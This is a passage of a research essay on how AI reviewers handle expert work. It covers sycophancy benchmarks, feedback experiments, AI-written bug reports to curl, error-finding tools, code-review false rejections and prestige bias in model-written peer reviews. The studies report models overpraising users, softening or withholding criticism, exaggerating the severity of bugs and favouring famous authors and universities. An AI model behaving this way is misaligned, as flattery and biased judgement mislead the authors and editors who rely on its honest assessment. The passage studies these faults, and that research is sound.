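The researchers also tried a simple remedy: they started the model's reply with "Wait a minute" and let the model continue. This made models push back more often and reduced the praise and indirectness, though it didn't always remove them. For some models in English, pushback became as common as when a user asked directly whether the statement was true. The models also objected to true statements more often, so some of the improvement may have come from a lower threshold for objecting.

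### How much affirmation is too much

Counting kind words is a poor way to detect softening, because some kindness is appropriate. Cheng and colleagues handle this by comparing models with people. Their benchmark score is the share of a model's replies that show a behaviour, such as validating the user's feelings or avoiding clear guidance, minus the share of human replies that do. A score of zero means the model shows the behaviour as often as people do.

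In 2025, Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, on 3,027 requests for personal advice. The models validated the user in 72% of replies, compared with 22% for people. They avoided direct guidance in 84%, compared with 21%, and accepted the user's framing of the situation in 88%, compared with 60%. The human replies were crowdsourced from people who had no working relationship to protect, so matching them isn't necessarily ideal. The benchmark also covers personal problems, not professional work.

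Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, offer a measure that fits reviewing better because it takes account of the quality of the work and the ability of the person who did it. They point out that praise for solving 5 + 5 may be appropriate for a child but would be sycophantic if a model gave it to a mathematics professor. In simplified form, their measure is:

excess praise = max(0, P − W)

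W = α × σ(β₀ + β₁ × (V − E))

P is the amount of praise in the reply. A model rates the intensity of each praising sentence from 0 to 1, and the researchers add up the ratings. W is the amount of praise the situation warrants, which depends on V, the quality of the user's contribution, and E, the quality expected from someone of the user's ability, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The S-shaped function σ keeps warranted praise within limits, and the researchers estimated α, β₀ and β₁ from human judgements about which replies praised too much. They calculate the excess separately for praise of the person, the process and the result, then take a weighted sum.

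Suppose α is 2, β₀ is −3 and β₁ is 5, all made-up values. The child and the professor both answer correctly, so V is 1 for each, but E is 0.2 for the child and 1 for the professor. Warranted praise is then about 1.5 for the child and 0.1 for the professor. A reply with 0.8 units of praise is not excessive for the child, but it exceeds what the professor warrants by about 0.7. Under this measure, expertise is a reason to give less praise for routine success, which is the opposite of flattering people for their rank.

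What counts as excessive depends on social norms, so Vennemeyer and colleagues checked the measure against the judgements of two experienced schoolteachers who had not helped design it. Given one reply that a teacher considered excessive and one that the same teacher did not, the measure ranked the pair correctly about 84% of the time, compared with 70% for a GPT-5.4 judge that was given the whole conversation.

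By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 overpraised in 12.0% of replies overall, GPT-5.4 in 15.1%, Qwen3 30B in 29.0% and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 32.3%. The rate varied greatly by task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overpraised in 0.3% of replies about chemistry questions and 1.3% about economics questions, but in 41.9% about moral reasoning, where GPT-5.4 reached 53.9% and DeepSeek V4 Flash 67.7%. Much of what reviewers assess, such as the significance of a paper or the design of a program, lacks the definite right answers that the chemistry and economics questions had. Requesting a review is also much like asking "What do you think?", and adding that question to the user's message raised the rate for all four models, in Qwen's case from 20.4% to 37.7%.

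Models adjusted their praise only slightly to the person's ability. On reasoning tasks, GPT-5.4 praised between 55.4% and 60.0% of users at every level of expected ability, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised 67.7% of the least able users and about 51% of the most able. On moral and philosophical topics, the models hardly adjusted their praise. Experts therefore received excess praise largely because models praised them much as they praised beginners. This fault is different from deferring to experts, so telling a model to ignore job titles wouldn't correct it.

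When applied to reviews, the measure can detect flattery but not withheld criticism. A reply that contains no praise scores zero, even if it leaves out a fatal error.

### What users like and what helps them

The tact view would be much stronger if people preferred gentler feedback and also produced better work after receiving it. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, studied both questions with GPT-5.4-mini, but in separate experiments. They instructed an "objective" version of the model to put accuracy first, correct errors directly, stay respectful and skip unnecessary praise. They told a "soft-sycophantic" version to affirm the user before raising concerns gently, and to move towards the user's view if the user objected. They told a "hard-sycophantic" version never to say the user was wrong. The baseline version had no special instructions.

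In one experiment, 200 people each discussed topics such as a four-day working week with one of the four versions. On a five-point scale for respect, the objective version averaged 3.66 and the hard-sycophantic version 4.47. People were also less satisfied with the objective version than with any other, and trusted it less than the baseline. But in a separate test, where a simulated user kept arguing for wrong answers, 81.9% of the objective version's final answers were correct, compared with 59.6% of the baseline's. People's ratings are therefore a poor guide to accuracy, which matters if developers train models on those ratings.

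The other experiment is closer to reviewing. In it, 198 participants each wrote two emails, one complaining about an order of headphones and one about noisy neighbours. They wrote a first draft alone, got at least two rounds of feedback from one version of the model, and submitted a final draft. The model could point out problems but was not allowed to rewrite the email. GPT-5.6 Sol graded the drafts from 0 to 5 and was not shown which version had given the feedback.

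| Version giving feedback | Average gain in quality | Average words added |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 0.337 | 14.65 |
| Baseline | 0.285 | 8.88 |
| Soft-sycophantic | 0.316 | 6.69 |
| Hard-sycophantic | 0.239 | 8.78 |

The quality of the final drafts did not differ significantly. Compared with the baseline, the objective version plausibly made them anywhere from 0.13 points worse to 0.18 points better. People added significantly more words after feedback from the objective version than from the soft-sycophantic one, so direct criticism doesn't seem to have discouraged them from revising. But Naveed and Fain report ratings of respect, trust and satisfaction only for the opinion discussions, so it's unclear whether the writers disliked direct feedback on their own work.

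The writing test was also easy for gentle feedback to pass, because the emails were short, the writers were not experts, and all four versions had the same extra instructions to identify problems in the draft. Softening a comment does little harm when the problem is an unclear sentence but could do a lot when it is a broken proof. In the opinion study, the instructions changed both the model's tone and its willingness to disagree, so the low ratings don't show which change people disliked.

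Another study suggests that people respond differently to friendliness and flattery. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) asked 877 people to read chatbot conversations and rate the chatbots. The ratings fell into three groups: excitement, obsequiousness and uncritical agreement. People tended to think well of chatbots that seemed excited to engage and badly of obsequious ones. Their views of chatbots that agreed uncritically were mixed. A reviewer could therefore show interest in an expert's work without flattering the expert or playing down the flaws.

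### One flaw in three wordings

A made-up example shows how tact differs from softening. A professor submits a proof about a method for training models by reducing their "loss", a number that measures how wrong they are. Step 3 of the proof starts from the point where the loss is smallest. But the paper assumes only that the loss is continuous and never negative, and such a function need not have a smallest value. For example, eˣ approaches zero as x decreases but never reaches it. The main theorem depends on Step 3, so the proof fails as written. The reviewer is certain of this and fairly confident that an extra assumption would repair the proof.

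A blunt report might read: "Step 3 is wrong. A continuous, non-negative function need not have a minimum, and eˣ has none. The main theorem depends on this step, so the proof fails. I am certain of this. Assuming that the loss grows without bound in every direction would probably fix it."

A tactful and complete report might read: "The overall strategy is clear, and I think the proof can probably be repaired. But as written, it fails at Step 3, which the main theorem depends on. This step uses a point where the loss is smallest, but the assumptions don't guarantee that one exists. For example, eˣ is continuous and never negative but has no minimum. I am certain about this problem, and fairly confident that assuming the loss grows without bound in every direction would solve it."

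A softened report might read: "This is an elegant and insightful proof. You may wish to say a little more about the minimum in Step 3, as some readers might appreciate a fuller discussion of the assumptions. This would further strengthen an already impressive paper."

You can tell tact from softening by giving the report to someone who doesn't know the reviewer's assessment and asking them what is wrong, how serious it is and how sure the reviewer is. The report passes if their answers match the assessment. A reader of either the blunt or the tactful report can tell that the loss may have no minimum, that the proof of the main theorem therefore fails, and that the reviewer is certain. A reader of the softened report would conclude that the explanation of Step 3 is a bit short and that the problem is minor. They couldn't tell how sure the reviewer is, because "might" could express either doubt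 or politeness.

The person answering should know enough to follow the report but less than the author does. A professor might reconstruct the whole problem from the words "minimum" and "assumptions", and the softened report would then pass because of the professor's expertise.

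## Whether AI reviewers should report only flaws they can demonstrate

The professor can check the blunt report about Step 3 in a minute, because it names a function with no minimum. Many criticisms include no such evidence. On the restraint view, an AI reviewer should report only flaws it can demonstrate, for instance with a counterexample, a failing test or two contradictory figures in a paper. The opposing view is that authors need to hear about a serious flaw even when it is only probable. Much of the dispute depends on how often the flaws that models report are real.

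### The case for restraint

Some of the best evidence for restraint comes from Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. The project used to pay people who reported security holes. For years, more than 15% of the reports described a real vulnerability, but in 2025 the share fell below 5% as the project received a flood of reports written by language models. At 15%, the maintainers investigate almost six false reports for each real one, and at 5% they investigate 19.

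Early in 2026, curl received seven reports within sixteen hours, according to ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*. Some described ordinary bugs, but after much work the team concluded that none described a vulnerability. Reporters also exaggerated the severity of their findings. LWN, a free software news site, quotes Stenberg as saying that "every report is labeled critical". He asked people to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports. Banning reporters failed because they could open new accounts, and shaming them in public helped only a little. In January 2026, curl stopped paying for reports.

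False reports take time to dismiss because they read like true ones. A person who wrote a long, precise bug report had usually spent hours studying the code, so maintainers could treat detail as a sign of quality. A language model can produce the same detail in seconds for a flaw that doesn't exist.

Running the model more often makes this worse. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which each run lists 10 possible issues and has a 10% chance of finding a critical error. After ten runs, the author has about 100 issues to check. On average one of them is critical, but there is a 35% chance that none is. The author may stop reading long before the end of the list.

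Even a correct criticism can waste an expert's attention. The mathematician who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026) received a note with a counterexample to a lemma in a paper they had co-written, and suspected that the sender had used AI. The counterexample was right, but the paper's theorem didn't depend on the lemma. The sender also missed a more basic mistake, an incorrect description of a definition that all the later results used.

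### What silence costs

The argument for also reporting flaws that a reviewer can't demonstrate is that a missed flaw can waste far more time than a false alarm. With the hours assumed earlier, a flag was worth reporting if it had even a 5% chance of being right. Consistent with this argument, the curl project stopped paying for reports but kept accepting them, even when fewer than one in twenty described a vulnerability. Stenberg also knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to fixes, according to a news story quoted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*.

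The reports then improved quickly. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, wrote in April that junk reports were no longer a problem. Almost every report now involved AI, and 15–16% described a confirmed vulnerability, at least as high a share as before the flood. More of the remaining reports identified ordinary bugs than before. Developers of Firefox, git, the Linux kernel and many other projects told him they saw the same trend. A project that had refused all AI-assisted reports because of its experience in 2025 would now be refusing nearly every report.

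Better reports didn't save the maintainers time. The reports arrived at about twice the 2025 rate, and Stenberg expected the overload to get worse, since someone has to verify and fix each real vulnerability. Reporting only demonstrable flaws can reduce the time experts lose to false alarms, but an accurate reviewer may still find more problems than they can handle.

Requiring reviewers to demonstrate every flaw they report also favours flaws that are easy to demonstrate. A reviewer of a drug trial might suspect that the doctors knew which patients were taking the drug, or that the researchers chose which outcome to emphasise after seeing the data. The reviewer may not be able to prove either from the paper alone. Under this rule, the review would list misprints and arithmetic errors but leave out suspected problems that could invalidate the trial.

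Authors seem willing to put up with some false alarms. ICML offered authors Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) before its 2026 deadline, and the tool also gave feedback to authors at STOC, a conference on theoretical computer science. Jayaram and colleagues surveyed authors at both conferences.

| Authors' answers | STOC (124 authors) | ICML (733 authors) |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback was very or mostly helpful | 92.7% | 90.7% |
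| Feedback was mostly or entirely factual | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| It found a significant theoretical error that took over an hour to fix | 11.6% | 35.4% |

At least a third of the STOC respondents and a quarter of the ICML respondents therefore seem to have valued feedback that they didn't consider mostly factual. False claims that a proof was wrong were among the most common complaints. The respondents may have been unusually enthusiastic, because the tool reviewed more than 4,700 submissions and most authors didn't answer. They also received the feedback privately, so a false alarm only wasted their time. It could do more harm if an editor saw it and rejected the paper.

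### How often reported flaws are real

In 2025, models were poor at finding errors in published papers. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) introduced SPOT, a collection of papers with errors that their authors had acknowledged or that had led to retractions. The best recall in the original tests was 21.1%. SPOT is less suited to measuring precision, because any real error missing from its answer key counts as a false alarm.

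In 2026, Jayaram and colleagues tested a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on SPOT. They used only the 26 mathematics and computer science papers with errors in equations or proofs, 29 errors in all. The model found 55.2% of the errors when asked once to review each paper, and 89.7% when run as part of PAT. PAT divides a paper into sections, spends more computing time on the difficult ones and has separate agents check each section. Another agent then removes duplicates and uses web searches to catch invented theorems and references. In one paper, the model accepted a false claim when asked once, but PAT refuted the claim with a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem.

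The rise from 21.1% to 89.7% overstates the progress. Many of SPOT's other errors involve images, such as duplicated figures, and the original grading required matching keywords, whereas Jayaram and colleagues accepted any logically equivalent description. Grading choices matter in other tests too. *FLAWS* (2025), which tested models on errors inserted into papers, compared automatic grading with human judgement on 190 hand-checked cases, then chose to count an error as found if either a text comparison or a language model matched it to the reviewer's answer. Jayaram and colleagues don't report PAT's precision on SPOT, so the result shows that PAT can find errors but not how many false alarms it raises.

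*To Err Is Human* (2025) measured the precision of an AI checker that listed 316 possible mistakes in 60 published AI papers. Researchers examined each possible mistake and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%, leaving roughly one false alarm per paper. In a separate test, the checker found 60.0% of 90 planted mistakes.

The researchers judged only 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes to be substantive, which is 27% of the original 316 flags. The checker itself rated 76 of the confirmed mistakes as substantive, and the researchers agreed about 62 of those. An author who read only the mistakes that the checker rated as substantive would have missed 24 of the 86 that the researchers did.

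This also helps explain why the checker's 83% precision doesn't contradict the 15% for reports to curl. Any genuine mistake the checker finds counts, however small, while a report to curl counts only if it identifies a security vulnerability. Precision depends on what the reviewer claims to have found, so a real bug reported as only a bug would not count as a false alarm.

An informal test by a mathematician suggests that newer models can be very precise. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers. It flagged mistakes in five, and all five were real. In some, it found counterexamples to stated theorems. One of the five was Castillo-Ramirez's own 2023 paper. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol found a mistake in the proof of a theorem and added that the theorem still seemed to hold. A co-author had noticed the same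 mistake a few months earlier.

Five correct flags out of five is encouraging but weak evidence, because a reviewer whose flags are right only 55% of the time would manage it about one time in twenty. Castillo-Ramirez also doesn't know how many mistakes the AI missed. The stronger argument is that a demonstrated flaw is quick to check. If a model shows that a lemma fails for n = 2, a mathematician can confirm it in minutes, whereas checking every proof in a paper could take weeks.

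### When models reject correct code

False alarms were much more common in an experiment on program code. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, used more than 700 small programming tasks, each with a correct solution and a buggy one. They asked five models to judge, without running the code, whether it met the task's written requirement. They requested either a verdict alone, a verdict with an explanation, or a verdict with an explanation and, if the verdict was no, a corrected version.

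The table shows how often the models rejected correct code in one of the three sets of tasks, HumanEval.

| Model | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% |

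Asking only for an explanation with the verdict had mixed effects, but every model rejected more correct code when it also had to offer a fix than when it gave only a verdict. The models usually caught slightly more bugs too, so much of the change looks like a lower threshold for reporting flaws. On another set of tasks, asking GPT-4o for an explanation and a fix nearly eliminated the 19 cases in which it had accepted buggy code. However, the number of correct programs it rejected rose from 184 to 451, or about 14 more wrong rejections for each extra bug caught.

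The explanations often gave readers little to check. Jin and Chen sorted the reasons for 4,190 wrong rejections. In 48.2%, the stated reason was a fault in the program's logic, often without an input that would make the program fail. In another 14.1%, the explanation relied on a requirement that the task didn't contain. GPT-4o sometimes rejected a program even though its own explanation described the code as correct.

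Models could also reach a correct verdict but explain it wrongly. When they rightly rejected buggy code, their explanations described the symptom, such as a wrong output, at least 91% of the time, but identified the type of bug only 38% to 75% of the time, depending on the model and the tasks. A programmer who trusted the explanation could fix the wrong thing.

Running the code prevented many wrong rejections. When a model rejected a program and proposed a fix, Jin and Chen ran both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o had written. If the original passed and the fix either behaved identically or broke something, they overruled the rejection. Across the five models, this reduced the average rate of wrong rejections from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval. The models accepted slightly more buggy code as a result, especially where the tests covered few cases. Many real programs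 have similarly limited tests, so the method may work less well outside a benchmark.

These results support a limited rule that a model should run a test, if it can, before it calls code broken. But the tasks were small, and the newest of the five models dates from 2025, so the error rates may not apply to current reviewers.

### Errors that formal proof exposed

In mathematics, the highest standard of demonstration is a formal proof, written in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step. The author's reputation doesn't affect the result, because a step passes only if it follows from earlier ones.

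In October 2026, the company Axiom Math released a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. A group is a mathematical description of symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof in more than 500 articles, totaling roughly 15,000 pages. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), dozens of AI agents directed by the company's staff translated the proof into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

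The work exposed mistakes throughout the published record. Axiom describes most of them as minor, such as misprints, wrong entries in tables and missing assumptions. It counts 34 noteworthy departures from the published arguments, or about one for every 440 pages. The announcement doesn't give the total number of errors, so the percentage that were noteworthy is unknown. None of the errors overturned the classification.

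The biggest problem was in the 1986 proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a technical result that the classification needs. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) explains that Axiom found counterexamples to a statement the proof depends on. The published proof was wrong, but the theorem is true, and *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) proves it by a different route.

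The error had survived for 40 years in one of the best-known projects in mathematics, so an AI reviewer shouldn't assume that a famous proof is sound just because experts have relied on it. The counterexamples showed only that the 1986 proof failed, and a reviewer that also called the theorem false would have been wrong.

### A trial that held back doubtful comments

An experiment at ICLR 2025 tested a form of restraint on a large scale. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) describe a system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5 that commented privately on human reviewers' reviews. It checked for vague criticisms, unprofessional remarks, and questions or misunderstandings that the paper already addressed. The researchers randomly selected 22,467 of the conference's 44,831 reviews to receive feedback.

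Two copies of the model suggested comments on each review, and a third combined them. A fourth removed inaccurate comments and nitpicks, and a fifth put the rest into a standard format. Automated checks then tested whether the feedback was constructive, addressed the reviewer, added something to the original remark and had the right format. If the feedback failed any check, the system started again, and after a second failure it sent nothing. 18,946 reviews received feedback, 2,692 needed none, and 829 received none because the feedback had failed the checks.

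These final checks concerned a comment's form more than its truth, so a polite, well-formatted comment that misread the paper could have passed. Accuracy depended more on the fourth model and on a strict rule that the system could allege a misunderstanding only if it was certain and could quote the relevant passage. As a result, it rarely alleged any. The trial didn't measure how many real misunderstandings the system left out, which is what critics of restraint worry about.

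Reviewers updated 26.6% of the reviews that got feedback, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Two AI researchers compared 100 pairs of original and revised reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised one 89% of the time. These pairs came from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions, so the figure doesn't describe the average review. Authors wrote 6% longer replies to reviewers selected for feedback. The papers' acceptance rates did not differ significantly.

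All the feedback went through the same checks, so the trial can't show whether the checks helped. It shows that experts will revise their work in response to AI criticism when most of the comments are requests to be more specific. It is weaker evidence of how they would respond to a claim that they were wrong.

### Assert, estimate or ask

The evidence favours making each claim only as strong as its support. Jin and Chen suggest that requests to a code reviewer should separate a "possible risk" from a "confirmed violation". A fuller rule would have the reviewer assert what it has demonstrated, give a probability for what it only suspects, and ask the author when the answer depends on something the author may know and the reviewer can't find out.

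Suppose an AI model reviews a cardiologist's report of a blood pressure drug trial and finds a flaw that anyone can verify. It can write, "The paper says that 212 patients took part, but the two groups contain 104 and 98, which makes 202. Ten patients are unaccounted for." The model has no reason to add "it seems" or "perhaps", whoever wrote the paper.

The model also finds signs of a statistical error but can't confirm it without the data. It might write: "I think there is about a 70% chance that the analysis treats repeated readings from one patient as if they came from different patients. The margins of error look too narrow for a trial of this size. If I am right, the main result may not be statistically significant. The analysis code would settle this." The cardiologist can see from the probability that the claim could be wrong, and from the last two sentences why it is still worth checking.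 The probability is useful only if the model is well calibrated. Developers can encourage calibration by training the model with scoring rules that reward honest probabilities.

Finally, the AI reviewer can ask about the missing patients: "Why did the ten patients leave the analysis? The result is probably unaffected if they withdrew before treatment began, but the main comparison is unreliable if the researchers removed them after seeing their results." The researchers know the answer, but it isn't in the paper. The AI reviewer still asserts that ten patients are missing and asks only why.

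A similar mixture would have suited a flaw that Axiom's system found in a theorem published by the economist Robert Aumann in 1976. *Economists have been teaching a broken proof for 50 years* (2026) reports that the system flagged an assumption that Aumann had stated but not proved. Scott Kominers, who had taught the theorem dozens of times, asked colleagues about it. They replied that it made sense and that "Aumann knows this". A reviewer could assert that the paper doesn't prove the assumption and ask whether a proof exists elsewhere. That would report the gap without claiming that Aumann had overlooked it or that the theorem was false.

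One objection is that questions make it easy to soften criticism. "Could you say a little more about the patient numbers?" sounds open-minded but hides the fact that ten patients are missing. The *Pushback in a Haystack* experiment suggests that readers may also miss hints.

The objection is a good reason to limit when a reviewer may ask a question instead of asserting a flaw. The reviewer should ask only about a specific fact that it has looked for and can't find, and should say what would follow from an unfavourable answer. If it could settle the matter by adding up a column or running a test, it should do that first. An editor should treat an unanswered question as an unresolved flaw, so that an author can't avoid the problem by ignoring the question.

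The reviewer also shouldn't phrase a demonstrated flaw as a question just because the author is eminent. If it would tell a medical student that ten patients are missing, it should tell the cardiologist too.

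## Evidence from peer review

Researchers have tested whether AI reviewers treat authors this evenly, mostly by showing a model the same scientific paper several times under different author names. In most of these experiments, models scored the paper slightly higher when its authors seemed distinguished. Two experiments found no effect, and one of those is the only one here that checked which flaws the models caught.

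### How human reviewers treat a Nobel laureate

Human reviewers provide a baseline for judging AI reviewers. In an experiment reported in *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) submitted a finance paper to a real journal. Two of them had written it: Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, a young researcher. Some reviewers saw only Smith's name on it, some saw only Inoua's, and some saw no name.

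| Author shown | Reviewers who recommended rejection |
|---|---|
| Smith | 23% |
| None | 48% |
| Inoua | 65% |

Compared with the anonymous version, showing Smith's name lowered the rejection rate by 25 percentage points, and showing Inoua's raised it by 17. The reviewers seem to have penalised the little-known author as well as favouring the famous one.

According to *Pandora's Box*, the team contacted 3,300 researchers, of whom 821 agreed to review the paper. The acceptance rate was 38.5% when the invitation named Smith, 30.7% when it named nobody and 28.5% when it named Inoua. People who accept because they admire Smith might also review Smith more kindly. To address this, the team took reviewers whose invitation had named nobody and randomly gave each of them one of the three versions of the paper.

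The 42-point gap between Smith and Inoua may not be typical, because it comes from one paper and few authors are as famous as Smith. Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and Maes (2025), in *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?*, also point out that the effect might be smaller in real editorial decisions, where more is at stake. Controlled experiments on bias in peer review are rare and can reach incompatible conclusions, according to *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review*. But Howell and colleagues cite another experiment with a similar result. In a randomised trial at a leading economics journal, hiding authors' names lowered the acceptance rate for authors from top-ranked institutions.

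### Changing one thing about the author

In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 252 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, half accepted and half rejected. Each model read the full paper, with one invented author and a university listed under the title, then wrote a short review and rated the paper from 1 to 10. The researchers instructed the models to be "extremely selective and critical". They then repeated the test, changing one detail about the author, such as seniority, publication record or university.

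The table shows how often six of the models gave each author the higher rating. The rest of the time, they rated the two equally. The figures are for accepted papers, and in the first two comparisons both authors were at leading universities.

| Model | Senior investigator / undergraduate | 100 top publications / none | Leading / lower-ranked university |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 23.8% / 6.3% | 42.9% / 0% | 15.3% / 6.2% |
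| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 41.3% / 4.8% | 31.7% / 11.1% | 25.2% / 7.4% |
| QwQ 32B | 27.0% / 6.3% | 42.9% / 4.8% | 22.7% / 9.8% |
| Mistral Small | 25.4% / 3.2% | 31.7% / 1.6% | 14.0% / 5.5% |
| Ministral 8B | 6.3% / 0% | 7.9% / 3.2% | 4.3% / 1.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.6% / 1.6% | 17.5% / 1.6% | 1.7% / 1.1% |

Ties were the most common result, but when the ratings differed, they usually favoured the more distinguished author. Senior investigators were compared with undergraduates in 36 sets, one for each combination of nine models, two kinds of university, and accepted or rejected papers. The senior investigator was favoured more often in 35 sets, and the two were favoured equally often in the other. In all 36 sets comparing authors with 100 publications at top venues to authors with none, the published author was favoured more often. Each set seems to rest on only 63 papers, so a single paper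 changes its percentages by 1.6 points. The direction of the effect is therefore much more certain than its size in any one model.

The university comparisons rest on more data, because the researchers tried eight leading and eight lower-ranked universities on every paper. They matched the invented authors' names to the university's country, so a model could have been responding to nationality. Nationality can't be the whole explanation, because Savannah State University, whose authors had common American names, won the fewest comparisons of all 16 universities with five of the nine models. Both groups also included Chinese and German institutions. The effect of gender was smaller and varied between models.

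To see whether such differences would change decisions, the researchers set a cut-off for each model based on ICLR's acceptance rate of 31.7%, using ratings from reviews with no author named. They then added an author and counted the papers that crossed the cut-off. With QwQ 32B, 21.4% of rejected papers became acceptances when the author was at a leading university, compared with 17.5% when the author was at a lower-ranked one. Most of the change therefore came from naming an author at all, and the university's rank accounted for only about four percentage points. In the four models for which the researchers report decisions, the share of rejected papers that became acceptances was two to seven percentage points higher with a leading university than with a lower-ranked one.

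Some reviews mentioned the university openly. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite wrote that an affiliation with Midlands State University in Zimbabwe "may raise questions about resources and reproducibility". The remark is worded like a flaw report but cites no location or evidence in the paper, and the model rated the same paper a point higher when the author was at MIT. QwQ 32B called an MIT affiliation "a good sign", wrote that it should focus on the content, and still gave the MIT author the higher rating. Occasionally it did the opposite, as when it gave a higher rating to an author from Savannah State after raising the possibility that this was their first submission to a top conference. The researchers chose these excerpts as illustrations, so they don't show how often such remarks occur.

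### Hard and soft ratings

In the table, Ministral 8B preferred the leading university in 4.3% of comparisons and the lower-ranked one in 1.5%, and gave equal ratings in the remaining 94.2%. Macharla Vasu and colleagues argue that the equal ratings hide a much stronger preference.

Before a language model writes a rating, it assigns a probability to each number it could write. The researchers call the number it considers most likely the hard rating. The soft rating is the average of all the possible numbers, weighted by their probabilities:

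soft rating = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

In a made-up example, a model reviewing a paper from MIT gives a 70% probability to a rating of 7 and 30% to a 6. When the same paper is labelled as coming from the University of Gondar in Ethiopia, the probabilities are 65% and 35%. The hard rating, which is the most probable one, is 7 both times, so the result is a tie. The soft rating, which is the average weighted by probability, is 6.70 for MIT and 6.65 for Gondar, so the result counts as a win for MIT.

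Measured this way, Ministral 8B preferred the leading university in 68.6% of comparisons and the lower-ranked one in 26.6%. The researchers suggest that training models to behave well may have made their final answers look neutral without removing the underlying preference.

The leading university's win rate rises from 4.3% with hard ratings to 68.6% with soft ones because soft ratings break nearly all the ties. Without ties, it won 74% of the hard comparisons and 72% of the soft ones, so the soft ratings show the same preference in many more papers, but not a more lopsided one. They also count a lead of 0.01 points as a win, so a high win rate can come from tiny differences. A simpler explanation for the ties is that whole numbers are too coarse to show such differences. Comparing the same model before and after its training in good behaviour would better test whether the training hid a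 preference.

Small differences in probability can still affect authors. Many AI systems choose their words partly at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities. If a system worked this way in the made-up example, the paper would get a 7 in 70% of reviews under MIT's name and 65% under Gondar's. No individual author would notice, but over thousands of reviews, Gondar's name would get about 50 fewer 7s per thousand.

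### Small penalties in 402,500 responses

Howell and colleagues looked for small effects by repeating the same reviews many times. They took ten recent papers from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* and combined each with 40 invented names and four universities. They paired Harvard with Bridgewater State University, and Stanford with California State University, Stanislaus, so that each prestigious university had a less prestigious counterpart in the same state. GPT-4o mini performed five tasks 50 times for each combination. As an editor, it scored the paper from 1 to 100 and decided whether to reject it immediately. As a reviewer, it gave another score, wrote comments and recommended whether to reject the paper. Including some reviews with no author named, this produced 402,500 responses.

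Papers from the less prestigious universities scored 1.0% lower with the editor and 0.6% lower with the reviewer. The reviewer recommended rejecting them 0.5 percentage points more often, compared with an average rejection rate of 6.7%. They also received 0.1% more comments, or about one extra comment per 100 reviews, but that difference was not significant at the 5% level. The comment counts therefore provide little evidence that the model withheld criticism from Harvard authors.

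The researchers ran many comparisons, which are likely to produce some false positives, so they checked which results met a stricter standard. The editor's lower scores for less prestigious universities met it in the physical, biological and social sciences, but most effects on rejection did not. The main exception was that women, relative to men at the same kind of university, fared worse at less prestigious universities than at prestigious ones, by 1.6 percentage points in rejection recommendations.

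Other papers have described the results more strongly. Macharla Vasu and colleagues, citing the 2025 version, say that identical papers are more likely to be rejected when they come from less prestigious institutions. The August 2026 version calls the effect on rejection small and mostly fragile.

Naming any author seemed to have a larger effect than the choice of university. The reviewer recommended rejection 1.7 percentage points less often when the paper had a named author, a difference of about a quarter of the average rejection rate. However, each task had only 500 anonymous reviews, compared with 80,000 with names. About 41 of the 500 recommended rejection, and 1.7 points is eight or nine reviews. Chance could easily change the count by that much, so this result is less certain than the total number of reviews suggests.

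The choice of papers may also make the effects look small. All ten had already been published in a selective journal, so few were close to rejection, and the editor never rejected any of the papers in the physical or social sciences. An author's university could matter more for a borderline paper.

### Famous economists and invented CVs

Famous author names affected GPT-4o mini's evaluations more than universities did. Pataranutaporn and colleagues took 27 economics papers from journals of varying quality and three papers written by AI, attached different names and universities to each, and collected 27,090 evaluations. For one question, the model rated from 0 to 10 how likely the paper was to get past the editor of a top-five economics journal.

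Papers attributed to top-ranked economists scored 0.38 points higher than identical papers attributed to economists much further down the same ranking. Papers from Harvard scored 0.21 points higher than papers with no university named. Papers actually published in a top-five journal scored only 0.16 points higher than papers from mid-ranked journals, so a famous name raised the score by more than twice that gap. Papers from top-five and mid-ranked journals both scored almost four points higher than papers from low-ranked journals, so the model did distinguish much weaker work.

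The researchers also tried a longer prompt, in which they described what top journals look for and said that well-known authors and prestigious institutions were likely to receive more attention and scrutiny. They meant this as an indirect instruction to examine such papers carefully. Harvard and MIT authors were still about two percentage points more likely to get a recommendation to accept the paper with at most very minor revisions. A direct instruction to ignore the author might have worked better, but the researchers didn't test one.

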